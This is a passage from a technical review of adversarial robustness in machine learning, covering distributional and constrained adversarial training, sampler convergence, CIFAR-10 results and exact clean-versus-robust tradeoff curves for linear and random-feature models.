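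They also list DRO among the sub-optimal choices of density, but they don't derive this connection. It is easy to make for order ∞, because perturbations of at most ε keep the altered distribution in the W∞ ball of radius ε, whatever density they are drawn from.

The description is wrong for finite orders, because the adversary may move some inputs outside Δ. The worst-case loss is then at least as high as the pointwise worst-case loss, whereas a sub-optimal density on Δ can only give a lower one.

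### Learning the density with an entropy term

Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, had already trained networks against a distribution of perturbations for each image. They allow point masses, so the best distribution without further conditions is a point mass on the worst perturbation, and the method reduces to ordinary adversarial training. To prevent this they add entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and maximise

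E[ ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ] + κ · H(λ), where H(λ) = −E[ log λ(δ) ].

The weight κ has much the same role as s, with entropy in place of the penalty on ∫ λ². If any density is allowed, the best one is proportional to exp(ℓ/κ). For the loss δ on [0, 1], the mean loss is 0.58 at κ = 1, 0.90 at κ = 0.1 and 0.99 at κ = 0.01. Unlike the truncated density, this one is positive at every perturbation.

Dong and colleagues do not sample from that exponential density. They fit a simpler distribution by gradient ascent, in one of three ways:

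- For each image, they learn a mean and a standard deviation for every pixel, draw Gaussian values, and pass them through ε · tanh, which keeps the perturbation within the limit. Each ascent step uses five samples, so training takes about five times as long as PGD training with the same number of steps.
- A second network, the generator, takes the image and outputs the means and standard deviations. This avoids fitting each image from scratch and makes training faster.
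- The generator takes random noise along with the image and outputs a perturbation directly. This allows more complicated distributions, but their density has no formula, so training maximises a lower bound on the entropy.

The first version did find more varied perturbations. Against an ordinarily trained network, the average distance between perturbed versions of the same image was 1.95, compared with 1.56 for PGD with random restarts. Against a PGD-trained network, it was about as strong an attack as 20-step PGD. Training with it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 48.3% to 50.6% under the strongest of several attacks on each image.

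Robustness generally improved as they raised κ from zero, then fell when κ was too large. This is better evidence that spreading perturbations helps than Robey and colleagues provide, because here the spread itself varied. The more flexible third version was no more robust than the second, so a richer family of distributions did not help by itself.

Dong and colleagues also prove a version of Danskin's theorem for their method. The usual theorem requires a compact set of choices, and a set of distributions may not be compact. They assume instead that the densities are bounded and equicontinuous, which rules out arbitrarily sharp peaks, and that the objective is continuously differentiable in θ. Under these assumptions, if only one distribution maximises the objective, the gradient of the worst-case objective is the gradient at that distribution. In practice, kinks and local maxima weaken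 this result, as they do the original theorem.

They distinguish their method from DRO because it finds a distribution for each input rather than modelling a change in the data distribution. The difference is smaller than they suggest, because the perturbed inputs together also form a distribution in the W∞ ball.

### How well the samplers converge

Most convergence results for Langevin samplers require a log-concave density (one whose logarithm is concave), which cannot have two separate peaks. Bubeck, Eldan and Lehec (2015), in *Sampling from a log-concave distribution with Projected Langevin Monte Carlo*, proved that the projected sampler reaches a smooth log-concave target on a bounded convex set in a number of steps polynomial in the dimension n. For the uniform distribution, their bound grows as n⁷, ignoring logarithmic factors. With n = 3,072, n⁷ is about 10²⁴, whereas Robey and colleagues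 tested between 1 and 20 steps. The bound is probably much too high, since in preliminary experiments Bubeck and colleagues found that the sampler performed at least as well as another sampler with a bound of n⁴.

The main obstacle is non-convexity rather than kinks. *The Langevin Monte Carlo algorithm in the non-smooth log-concave case* (2021) gives polynomial bounds even when the negative log density has kinks, provided it changes at a bounded rate and is convex. A deep network's loss does not generally provide that convexity. Robey and colleagues give the softmax output of a convolutional network as an example of a log-concave function. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, is log-concave in the scores, but the scores are not linear in the pixels, so the property does not carry over to perturbations of the image.

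A two-class linear classifier does qualify, because its cross-entropy is log-concave in the input. But its worst perturbation has an exact formula, so no sampler is needed.

*Projected Stochastic Gradient Langevin Algorithms for Constrained Sampling and Non-Convex Learning* (2020) gives finite-time bounds without assuming log-concavity. They cover non-convex losses on compact convex sets, the setting closest to neural networks. Convergence can still be extremely slow, because the walk has to cross the valley between two peaks to move from one to the other, and the expected time grows exponentially with the valley's depth, measured in log loss, divided by T. At the low temperatures that worked best, a walk of 20 steps will almost always stay near the peak it first climbs, as PGD does.

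None of these theorems covers the update with Laplace noise inside the sign. Robey and colleagues also omit the Metropolis–Hastings step, which would correct the sampling error by rejecting some moves.

Projection also introduces error. In *Constrained Sampling with Primal-Dual Langevin Monte Carlo*, Chamon, Karimi and Korba (2024) used the projected sampler on a two-dimensional Gaussian restricted to a disc. It placed almost 25% of its samples on the boundary, where the correct share was 0.14%. This bias may help in adversarial training, because the worst perturbations often lie on the boundary of Δ. For a linear model with a limit on each pixel, they lie at the corners of Δ.

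## Holding the loss on clean data below a limit

The min-max objective does not limit how much accuracy a network may lose on unaltered images. Robey and colleagues add such a limit as a constraint:

minimise E[ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ] over θ, subject to E[ ℓ(θ; x, y) ] ≤ τ.

The solution is the network with the lowest robust risk among those whose clean risk is at most τ. (The paper writes ρ for τ.)

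### A limit instead of a fixed weight

The usual alternative is to minimise the robust risk plus ν times the clean risk, with ν fixed before training. TRADES combines its two terms this way. For example, if a model has one parameter θ between 0 and 1, a clean risk of θ² and a robust risk of 1 + (1 − θ)², the weighted sum of the two risks is smallest at θ = 1/(1 + ν).

| Weight ν | Clean risk | Robust risk |
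|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.44 |

If the clean risk must not exceed 0.25, a weight of 0.5 exceeds the limit, and a weight of 2 gives up more robustness than the limit requires. The right weight is 1, but for a neural network nobody knows the right weight in advance. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties, reports the same pattern in a small classification task where the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. Each fixed weight either missed the target or overshot it and lost accuracy.

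Primal-dual training finds the weight as it goes along. Starting from ν = 0, it repeats three steps:

1. Search for a harmful perturbation of each example in the batch, with PGD or the Langevin sampler.
2. Update θ by a gradient step on the robust loss plus ν times the clean loss.
3. Replace ν with max(0, ν + η·(clean risk − τ)), where η is a small step size.

While the clean risk is above τ, ν rises and the next updates put more weight on clean images. Once the clean risk is below τ, ν falls and the updates shift weight back to robustness. In the one-parameter example, with η = 1 and the objective fully minimised over θ each time, ν rises from 0 to 0.75, 0.83 and 0.88, approaching 1. On CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues observed ν rise at first and begin to fall after several epochs.

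The final ν also gives the rate at which the lowest possible robust risk rises as the limit tightens. In the example, tightening the limit from 0.25 to 0.24 raises that risk by about 0.01, which is ν times the change in the limit.

### Why averaging networks closes the duality gap

The dual value is a lower bound on the constrained minimum. Neural networks make the problem non-convex, so the two values can differ. Suppose only two networks are available and the limit τ on clean risk is 0.25. Network A has a clean risk of 0.1 and a robust risk of 1.5. Network B has a clean risk of 0.5 and a robust risk of 0.9. Only A meets the limit, so the constrained minimum is 1.5.

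The Lagrangian, which is the robust risk plus ν times the excess over the limit, is 1.5 − 0.15ν for A and 0.9 + 0.25ν for B. The smaller of the two is highest at ν = 1.5, where both equal 1.275. The duality gap is therefore 1.5 − 1.275 = 0.225.

Now add a network whose output is 0.625 times A's plus 0.375 times B's. If the loss is convex in the output, the new network's clean and robust risks are no higher than the same weighted averages of A's and B's risks. Its clean risk is at most 0.25 and its robust risk at most 1.275, so it meets the limit with a robust risk no higher than the old dual value. A class of networks that can closely approximate such averages should therefore have a small duality gap.

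Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, built a general theory on this idea, and Robey and colleagues adapted it to robust risk. Their theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The model class is rich: for any weighted average of two networks' outputs, some network in the class is within α of it at every input.
- The limit is strictly feasible: some network has a clean risk below τ − Mα, where M is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the output.
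- Both losses converge uniformly: for all networks in the class at once, the average clean loss and the average worst-case loss on N training examples are within ζ of their expected values, with high probability.
- The loss is convex in the network's output, as well as bounded.

Let P be the lowest robust risk achievable within the limit, and D the value of the dual problem on the training sample. Then, with high probability,

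|P − D| ≤ (1 + ν̄)(Mα + ζ),

where ν̄ is the largest of the optimal multipliers that appear in the proof. In addition, some network that minimises the training Lagrangian at the optimal ν has a clean risk of at most τ + ζ. With M = 1, α = 0.01, ζ = 0.02 and ν̄ = 2, the dual value is within 0.09 of P and the limit is exceeded by at most 0.02.

Robey and colleagues give Mα without the factor 1 + ν̄. In their proof, they tighten the limit by Mα, which adds νMα to the Lagrangian, but they then drop this term. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) includes the factor in the general version of the bound.

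The factor matters most for tight limits. If some network has zero clean risk and a robust risk of R, its Lagrangian is R − ντ. The optimal dual value cannot be negative when the loss is non-negative, so the optimal ν is at most R/τ. For R = 5, this bound is 10 when τ = 0.5 and 50 when τ = 0.1.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to expected loss but does not directly cover the error rate, because the zero-one loss is not convex. Cross-entropy is convex in the output probabilities, but it grows without bound as the probability of the correct label approaches zero, so the theorem applies only if the network keeps that probability above some fixed positive value.

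Uniform convergence is the least secure assumption. Robey and colleagues cite established results for the clean loss of neural networks, but only growing evidence for the worst-case loss. They also overstate the theorem's advantage over fixed weights, for which classical theory bounds only the combined loss. If both losses converge uniformly, they do so for every network in the class, including one trained with a fixed weight. The specific advantage of the constrained problem is that it lets the user choose which clean risk to aim for.

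Computing the dual value D also requires exact solutions to two hard problems: finding the worst perturbation of each training example and finding the best θ for each ν. Chamon and Ribeiro's convergence theorem allows a nearly optimal θ, but they note that it does not hold when training alternates single updates of θ and ν. They got good results by updating ν only once per epoch, which lets θ get closer to its best value for the current ν before ν changes again.

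None of this certifies a trained network against attack, because PGD can miss the worst perturbations. A small |P − D| also doesn't mean that P is low.

### Whether the returned network meets the limit

At ν = 1.5 in the two-network example, A and B both minimise the Lagrangian, but B's clean loss exceeds the limit. The theorem guarantees only that some minimiser is nearly feasible. Training doesn't settle on A either, because the loop selects B whenever ν is below 1.5, which raises ν, and A whenever ν is above 1.5, which lowers it.

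One remedy is to choose between the networks at random for each prediction. Using A with probability 0.625 gives an average clean risk of 0.25 and an average robust risk of 1.275. The convergence theorem in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) relies on this kind of randomisation. In practice, randomising would mean storing many versions of a large network.

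Elenter and colleagues measured the oscillation in a fairness problem. Their network predicted reoffending from the COMPAS criminal-justice dataset, and the constraints limited how far its predictions could change when the recorded race or gender changed. After accuracy had settled, the network broke at least one constraint in 85% of iterations. Stopping training at an arbitrary iteration would therefore usually have produced a network that broke a constraint.

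They also proved that, under stronger assumptions, every minimiser at the optimal multipliers, not just one, nearly matches the constraint values of the ideal solution. The bound on the error shrinks with the square root of α, so an approximation 100 times as good makes the bound about ten times smaller. In their experiment, richer models reduced the largest violation by up to a factor of ten, and the final network was about as accurate and fair as random selection among networks.

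Their theorem does not transfer easily to adversarial training because it requires an objective that is strongly convex and smooth in the network's output function, and a maximum over perturbations is generally not differentiable where two perturbations tie for the largest loss. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) repeats the warning that the last network need not be the best and that some minimisers may be infeasible, but its experiments produced feasible networks with single gradient steps.

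In *AL-CoLe*, Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025) add a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian for exceeding the limit. In the two-network example with ν = 0, a penalty weight of 10 adds 10 × 0.25² = 0.625 to B's total, raising it to 1.525. This is higher than A's 1.5, so the method selects A and the duality gap disappears. Boero and colleagues prove that the sequence of networks becomes feasible asymptotically, without averaging or randomisation. The proof still requires successive networks to get ever closer to the global minimum of the new objective.

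On COMPAS, their multipliers oscillated much less. Flipping the recorded gender changed 1.5% of the final network's predictions, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary Lagrangian method. They did not test adversarial robustness.

### The 2021 results on CIFAR-10

Robey and colleagues compared their constrained method with earlier ones on a ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255. The attack was PGD with 20 steps.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
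|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| MART | 78.9% | 49.8% |
| Constrained, τ = 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| Constrained, τ = 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| Constrained, τ = 1.0 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| Fixed weight, ν = 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| Fixed weight, ν = 1.0 | 84.5% | 45.8% |

(The paper is inconsistent about two of the constrained rows. Elsewhere it gives a clean accuracy of 83.8% for τ = 0.8, and it labels the last limit 1.1.)

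At τ = 0.5 and τ = 0.8, the constrained method was more accurate than PGD training on both clean and attacked images. At τ = 1.0, it was 3.6 points more accurate under attack but 1.7 points less accurate on clean images. At τ = 0.8, it was also more accurate than TRADES and MART on both kinds of image, and an epoch took about as long as a TRADES epoch. Robey and colleagues concluded that this performance depended on adapting ν during training.

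Their ablation weakens that conclusion. With the weight ν fixed at 0.1, the method kept nearly all of its advantage over the older methods and beat the constrained version with τ = 0.5 on both measures. Robust accuracy rose from 45.8% to 49.5% as the fixed weight fell from 1.0 to 0.1. That was the smallest value tested, so a lower weight might have done better. Adaptive training achieved the best robust accuracy, but the comparison includes no measure of variation between runs.

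The ablation's fixed-weight runs can be compared with TRADES because both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the robust loss and cross-entropy as the clean loss. Apart from an overall scale, a fixed ν corresponds to TRADES with β = 1/ν. The TRADES baseline used β = 6, or ν ≈ 0.17, which lies between the fixed weights of 0.1 and 0.2. Both of those runs had a clean accuracy above 86%, while the baseline had 80.7%. The weight was fixed in all three runs, so adapting ν cannot explain the difference. Other training choices, such as the learning rate relative to the size of the loss, must account for much of it.

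Changing τ controlled the tradeoff. At τ = 0.1, clean accuracy was 93.0% and robust accuracy was 1.5%. At τ = 0.4, they were 86.4% and 44.3%. For a larger network, ResNet-50, however, robust accuracy peaked at 52.0% with τ = 0.6 and fell to 49.9% at τ = 1.1. Loosening the limit can never raise the lowest achievable robust risk, so this decline must come from imperfect training, overfitting or the difference between the training loss and the error rate.

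A limit on the clean loss is easier to interpret than a weight, but it does not directly limit the error rate. By the earlier cross-entropy bound, a clean risk of τ guarantees an error rate of at most τ/0.69, which is about 14% for τ = 0.1. For τ = 0.8 the bound is above 100%, so the constraint alone guarantees nothing about accuracy. Users may therefore have to try several limits, as they would with weights. Robey and colleagues tested eleven limits and ten weights.

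### Stronger attacks and the current leaderboard

PGD with 20 steps is no longer an adequate test by itself. Croce and colleagues report that AutoAttack gave better estimates of robust accuracy than the original publications for almost all the defences in a large study. RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test but also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence. One entry's robust accuracy fell from 75.28% under AutoAttack to 73.10% under an attack adapted to its added component, and it lost first place as a result.

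In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench at ε = 8/255 had 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. It is a very large network trained with 300 million synthetic images. The top CIFAR-100 network had 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. The constrained method is not on the CIFAR-10 list. A closer comparison is a ResNet-18 from 2022, trained without extra data, which reached 85.71% clean accuracy and 52.48% under AutoAttack. Both figures are higher than those of the constrained network with τ = 0.8, which was tested against a weaker attack.

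*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) is missing from the list but reports a still higher result, with 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack. The model is a large vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, trained on CIFAR-10 and 50 million synthetic images. Clean and robust accuracy have therefore risen together, mainly through more data, larger networks and longer training.

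Their objective was ordinary TRADES with a fixed weight, so adaptive weights are not necessary for high performance. But the experiments also show why a limit could help. Earlier work had found β = 5 best for a different architecture, while β = 3 was better for the transformer. In a smaller transformer, raising β from 2 to 6 changed robust accuracy by only about 0.6 points but lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1%. A suitable limit on clean risk could have ruled out the higher values without a search over β.

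### Constraints in recent fine-tuning

Limits are particularly useful when a model already works well and fine-tuning might damage it. *LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, 2025) applies the constrained approach to CLIP, which represents images and text as vectors in a shared space. Training minimises the distance between the fine-tuned model's vector for an attacked image and the original model's vector for the clean image. A constraint keeps the fine-tuned model's vector for the clean image close to the original model's vector for it.

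Each image has its own limit, so each needs its own multiplier. Because storing and updating a separate number for every image would be awkward, a small second network predicts the multiplier from the original vector. After several updates of the image model, training updates this network once, raising the multipliers where the limit is exceeded.

In the tests, LORE reached higher robust accuracy than a fixed penalty weight at similar or better clean accuracy. It also avoided the early collapse in clean accuracy that occurred with unconstrained fine-tuning at large ε. But the fixed penalty used the same weight for every image, and Khodabandeh and colleagues found that per-image multipliers worked much better than a shared one. Some of the gain may therefore come from treating images differently rather than from enforcing a limit.

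They also prove that the constraint limits the change in an image's cosine similarity to any text. If the squared distance the image's vector moves is at most 10% of its original squared length, the similarity changes by at most 0.63. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, so this bound is too loose to guarantee that the classification stays the same.

*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) uses the same loop for a different kind of robustness, and its method doesn't defend against perturbed inputs. A steering vector is a direction added to a language model's internal activations to change its behaviour, and it can weaken the model's safety training. The method adjusts the vector to restore safety, subject to limits on how much of the intended effect it loses and how often the model refuses harmless requests. The multipliers usually stabilised, and the final vectors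 met both limits closely.

### Robustness to most perturbations

Relaxing the robustness requirement can also reduce the drop in clean accuracy. The semi-infinite program gives each example a ceiling that its loss must not exceed under any perturbation. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) let the loss exceed the ceiling for a small share ρ of perturbations drawn from a chosen distribution, such as the uniform distribution on Δ. Training then minimises the average, over examples, of the lowest ceiling that satisfies this weaker condition.

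For the zero-one loss, an image counts as an error only if the classifier mislabels more than a share ρ of its perturbed versions. For other losses, the ceiling is the 1 − ρ quantile of the loss over perturbations. If the loss is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the worst case is 1, but with ρ = 0.01 the ceiling is 0.99. At ρ = ½ the ceiling is the median loss, which need not equal the mean loss used in random augmentation.

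Robey and colleagues prove that under this relaxation, in certain high-dimensional settings, the best probabilistically robust classifier is as accurate on clean data as the best ordinary one. They also show that learning it takes no more data than learning an ordinary classifier, whereas learning one that is robust in the worst case can take arbitrarily more. On CIFAR-10, their method beat every baseline by six percentage points when the test required robustness to 99% of perturbations, and it needed much less computation than adversarial training.

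But the protection against an attacker can be very weak. Take a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs whose weights all have size m. An attacker who can move each input by ε can shift the score by 3,072εm. If each input instead moves by a random amount between −ε and ε, the shifts mostly cancel, and the score has a standard deviation of 32εm. In 99% of cases the score falls by less than about 75εm, which is 2.4% of the attacker's shift. Even with ρ at one in a billion, the figure rises only to about 6%. A classifier can therefore withstand almost every random perturbation of an image and still misclassify the image after one step of the fast gradient sign method.

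The relaxed requirement suits sensor noise and other disturbances that nobody has chosen to cause harm. It is easy to check by sampling. If 299 random perturbations of an image produce no error, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all its perturbations would. This test works for any network, but it does not rule out attacks, since an attacker needs to find only one perturbation that causes an error.

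## Exact tradeoff curves for linear and random-feature models

A limit on clean risk matters only if a model has to give up some clean performance to become more robust. Imperfect training and weak attacks make this tradeoff hard to measure in deep networks, but formulas give the clean and adversarial risk exactly or almost exactly for linear regression and a few other simple models.

Each model in a class corresponds to a point on a graph, with clean risk on the horizontal axis and robust risk on the vertical axis. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model in the class does better on one risk without doing worse on the other. The points of the Pareto optimal models form the Pareto front. If the front is a single point, one model minimises both risks and there is no tradeoff.

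Minimising the robust risk plus ν times the clean risk is equivalent to lowering a line of slope −ν until it just touches the plotted region. Limiting the clean risk to τ selects the lowest point on or to the left of a vertical line at τ. The two methods can select different models. For example, if the only models available are three with clean and robust risks of (1, 3), (2, 2.5) and (3, 1), all three are Pareto optimal. The weighted sum for the middle model is 2ν + 2.5, which is lower than the first model's only if ν < 0.5 and lower than the last model's only if ν > 1.5, so no weight selects the middle model, but a limit of τ = 2 does. This cannot happen when both risks are convex in the parameters, as they are for linear regression with squared loss.

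### The closed form for squared loss

Let a linear model predict a number y by x·θ, and write R for its clean risk, E[(y − x·θ)²]. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, used the dual to derive the order-2 worst-case risk given earlier, here for inputs moved by Euclidean distance:

robust risk = (√R + ε‖θ‖)².

Let e = y − x·θ be the error on one example. Moving x a distance r along θ, in the direction that makes the error worse, raises |e| to |e| + r‖θ‖, and no other move of that length does more. At a transport price γ, the adversary therefore maximises

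(|e| + r‖θ‖)² − γr².

If γ is below ‖θ‖², this grows without bound. If γ is above ‖θ‖², the best distance is r = |e|‖θ‖/(γ − ‖θ‖²), and the surrogate is φγ = γe²/(γ − ‖θ‖²). The robust risk is then the smallest value over γ of

γε² + γR/(γ − ‖θ‖²).

The minimum is at γ = ‖θ‖² + ‖θ‖√R/ε, and substituting this value gives the formula. At this γ, r = ε|e|/√R, so the adversary moves each input in proportion to its existing error, and all the errors grow by the same factor.

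### A worked example

Let y = x·θ₀ + w, where the noise w has variance 1, the true coefficient vector θ₀ has length 1, and the features are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1. Let the perturbation size be ε = 0.5. A linear model with coefficients θ has clean risk 1 + ‖θ − θ₀‖². Its clean and adversarial risks depend only on the length of θ and its distance from θ₀, so every model on the tradeoff curve is θ₀ multiplied by a number between 0 and 1.

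| Share of θ₀ kept | Clean risk | Robust risk | Weight ν that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.25 | infinite |
| 0.9 | 1.01 | 2.117 | 5.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 2.016 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.16 | 1.896 | 0.44 |
| 0.423 | 1.333 | 1.866 | 0 |

The first row is the clean optimum and the last is the robust optimum. A limit of τ = 1.04 selects the same model as a weight of 2.2. Starting from the clean optimum, shortening θ₀ by a tenth raises the clean risk by 1% and lowers the robust risk by 6%. Near the robust optimum, the same improvement in robust risk raises the clean risk by much more.

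As ε grows, the robust optimum shrinks, reaching zero at ε = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. From that point on, the best robust model ignores the input and predicts 0, and both risks equal 2. The input's component along θ₀ has variance 1, so an adversary with ε = 1 can set that component to zero in every example, which removes all the information about y. Noise makes predicting 0 optimal at a smaller ε. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of features. With 3,072 features, a typical input has length 55, so an average move of less than 2% of that length is enough to erase the signal.

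The tradeoff in this example also depends on the noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the robust optimum shortens θ₀ by σε/√(1 − ε²), as long as this is less than 1. With σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the optimum keeps 94% of θ₀. With no noise, it keeps all of θ₀ for any ε below 1, and the front is a single point. This is because √R is then the distance from θ₀, which rises faster than ε‖θ‖ falls, whereas with noise a slight shortening barely raises √R but reduces ε‖θ‖ in proportion.

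For correlated features with covariance matrix Σ, Mehrabi and colleagues show that each model on the front is either zero or the ridge regression solution (Σ + kI)⁻¹E[yx], where k depends on ε and ν. The clean optimum is always θ₀, so its standard and adversarial risks don't depend on the correlation. In their plots, the robust end of the front moved as the correlation changed, and a larger ε made the front longer.

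### Other norms, up to a constant factor

The front has no such simple formula for a general norm. *Robust Linear Regression* (Dohmatob and Scetbon, 2023) estimates the lowest robust risk against a pointwise adversary among linear models whose clean risk is below a limit. The estimate holds for any norm and any covariance, but only up to a constant factor.

Their main theorem gives a "free lunch" threshold for clean risk. If the limit on clean risk is above this threshold, some model within the limit has a robust risk within a constant factor of the lowest possible. The threshold is 1.04 in the worked example. Even the clean optimum there has a pointwise robust risk only 16% above the lowest possible, but the approximation behind the theorem can be off by as much as 80%, so the theorem is too coarse to show the tradeoff.

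It is more useful when accurate models are many times less robust than the most robust one. For a numerical example of a case they consider, take 10,000 independent features with standard deviation 0.01, of which 1,000 have a coefficient of 1 and the rest 0, and no noise. An attacker can move every feature by 0.001, a tenth of its standard deviation. The true coefficients have a clean risk of 0, but the attack can shift their prediction by 1, so their robust risk is 1. Always predicting 0 has a risk of 0.1, with or without the attack. Any linear model that cuts this clean risk to a quarter, 0.025, has a robust risk of at least 0.25. So a severe tradeoff can exist without noise if the attack is strong compared with the signal.

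### Two Gaussian classes

For classification, Mehrabi and colleagues studied two classes with labels y = ±1 and Gaussian inputs x with mean yμ and covariance Σ. The classifier predicts the sign of x·θ, and the loss is zero-one. Its clean error is Φ(−a), where a = μ·θ/√(θᵀΣθ) and Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function.

With Euclidean perturbations and identity covariance, the front is a single point. An input's distance from the decision boundary, negative on the wrong side, is then Gaussian with a mean a that depends on the direction of θ and a variance of 1 that does not. Raising a shifts the distribution farther onto the correct side, which lowers the clean error and means that attacks need larger perturbations to succeed. The direction θ = μ maximises a and therefore minimises both risks. This holds for every order p because the adversary's best strategy depends only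 on these distances.

Other norms can create a tradeoff. Suppose there are two features, μ = (1.5, 0.5), the covariance is still the identity, and a pointwise adversary can move each feature by up to 0.5. The clean optimum weights the features 3 to 1 and has a clean error of 5.7% and a robust error of 17.1%. Ignoring the second feature raises the clean error to 6.7% but lowers the robust error to 15.9%. The second feature helps on clean data, but the adversary can cancel the difference between the class means in that feature.

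A different covariance can have the same effect even with Euclidean perturbations. A feature whose class means are close together is still reliable on clean data if it has very little noise, so the clean optimum gives it a large weight. A small perturbation to that feature can then move the input across the decision boundary.

Mehrabi and colleagues trace the front by minimising weighted sums of the two errors. They justify this by saying that the zero-one loss is convex in θ, but it is not. For a single example with x = 1 and y = 1, the loss is 1 at θ = −3 and 0 at θ = 1. Convexity would require a loss of at most ½ at the midpoint, θ = −1, but the loss there is 1. Their weighted sums may therefore miss parts of the front, as in the example with three models. Setting a limit on clean error would avoid this problem, and such a limit is easy to impose because, for any limit below 50%, the values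 of θ that satisfy it form a convex set. The single-point result is unaffected, since it doesn't rely on convexity.

In more recent work on trained models, the tradeoff also depends on the data. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) concerns simplified transformers that learn to classify from examples supplied with the input. With unlimited data, adversarial training does not reduce their clean accuracy on the simplest mixtures in the paper, but it reduces it by a fixed amount on the others. When accuracy falls, the best robust classifier points in a different direction from the best clean one.

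All these fronts cover only linear rules. A nonlinear model might do better on both risks, and proving limits for arbitrary classifiers requires a different argument.

### Wider networks with random features

A random-feature model is a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the output weights, so the squared loss is convex in the trained parameters. Mehrabi and colleagues used such models to learn a random quadratic function of d = 10 inputs, observed with noise of standard deviation 2. They tried widths of 250, 500, 750 and 1,000, drawing the first layer 15 times for each, and used 500,000 inputs to compute the risks.

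Wider networks had lower clean risk and lower robust risk, but the front did not get any shorter. The robust risk here is only the first-order approximation for small ε:

R + 2ε √( E[ ((f(x) − f̂(x))² + σ²) · ‖∇f̂(x)‖² ] ),

where f is the true function and f̂ is the network's. This formula explains why width alone cannot remove the tradeoff. Even a network that learned f perfectly would have a second term of 2εσ times the root mean square gradient of f. As in the linear example, flattening f̂ slightly would reduce that term by more than it raised the clean risk. If there were no noise, the second term would vanish for a perfect fit, and so would the tradeoff to first order. The experiment used only one noise level, with a variance of 4, so it doesn't test this.

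### Limited data

With 500,000 inputs and at most 1,000 parameters, sampling error was negligible. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, analysed adversarial training when data are scarcer. They let the number of training examples n and the number of features d grow together at a fixed ratio. Their adversary is pointwise, and for Gaussian data its robust risk is

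R + 2√(2/π) · ε‖θ‖√R + ε²‖θ‖².

The only difference from the order-2 formula is the factor √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, which appears because the pointwise adversary cannot perturb inputs with large errors more than other inputs. In the worked example, the front runs from (1, 2.05) to (1.23, 1.76), and predicting 0 becomes optimal at ε ≈ 0.89 instead of 0.71.

Javanmard and colleagues plotted this front alongside the risks of models trained on finite samples. They fixed the test adversary at ε = 0.5 and varied the training ε to draw one curve for each ratio n/d. The curves approach the front as n/d grows. Javanmard and colleagues proved that, in the limit, every point on the front that minimises a weighted sum of the two risks can be reached with some training ε. Their theory replaces the random training problem with a min-max problem in five scalar variables. Its predictions closely matched the results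 of models trained by gradient descent with 1,000 features.

With few examples per feature, the curves are far from the front. In the worked example, ordinary least squares has a clean risk of n/(n − d) when n is larger than d. At two examples per feature this is 2, no better than always predicting 0, and the robust risk is about 4.1. The clean risk therefore rises by 1 between unlimited data and two examples per feature, but changes by only 0.23 from one end of the front to the other.

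In this situation a little adversarial training improves clean risk as well. For small ε and c = n/d above 1, their expansion gives a clean risk in this example of about

c/(c − 1) − 1.6ε · c/(c − 1)².

This is 2 − 3.2ε at two examples per feature, but 1.11 − 0.20ε at ten. In the plots for ten examples per feature, adversarial training began to do harm at ε of about 0.15. Adversarial training shrinks the coefficients, which makes them less sensitive to noise in the sample but also biases them towards zero. With more data, reducing that sensitivity helps less, so the bias begins to dominate at a smaller ε.

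The amount of data also changes the effect of width. In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) analysed random-feature models trained adversarially on finite samples, where the true function was linear. When the adversary was very weak, extremely wide networks had the lowest test error. With a stronger adversary, extra width often raised the robust risk. In one case with no noise, three examples per input dimension and ε up to 0.5, the best network had somewhat more parameters than training examples, and wider ones did worse.

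This is consistent with the earlier random-feature experiment. With nearly unlimited data, a wider network only offers more functions to choose from, but with limited data it can also fit the noise in the training set. Fitting that noise requires steep functions, which are easy to attack.

At ε of 1 or more, the adversarially trained networks of every width did worse than always predicting 0. Hassani and Javanmard call this somewhat surprising, but there was little room to improve on predicting 0 at that radius. With a noise variance of 0.5, one of the levels they used, even the best linear model stops beating that constant prediction at ε ≈ 1.02, so at ε = 1 almost anything the network learns from a finite sample is likely to make it worse.

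Aolaritei, Shafiee and Dörfler (2022), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation in High Dimensions*, similarly analyse Wasserstein balls of orders 1 and 2. They calculate how far the estimated coefficients are from the true ones, so one can find the radius with the smallest error without retraining at each candidate radius. For order 2, the exact result requires d/n to be below a certain bound. Their radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n because it is meant to correct for sampling error.

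### A radius that does not depend on the noise

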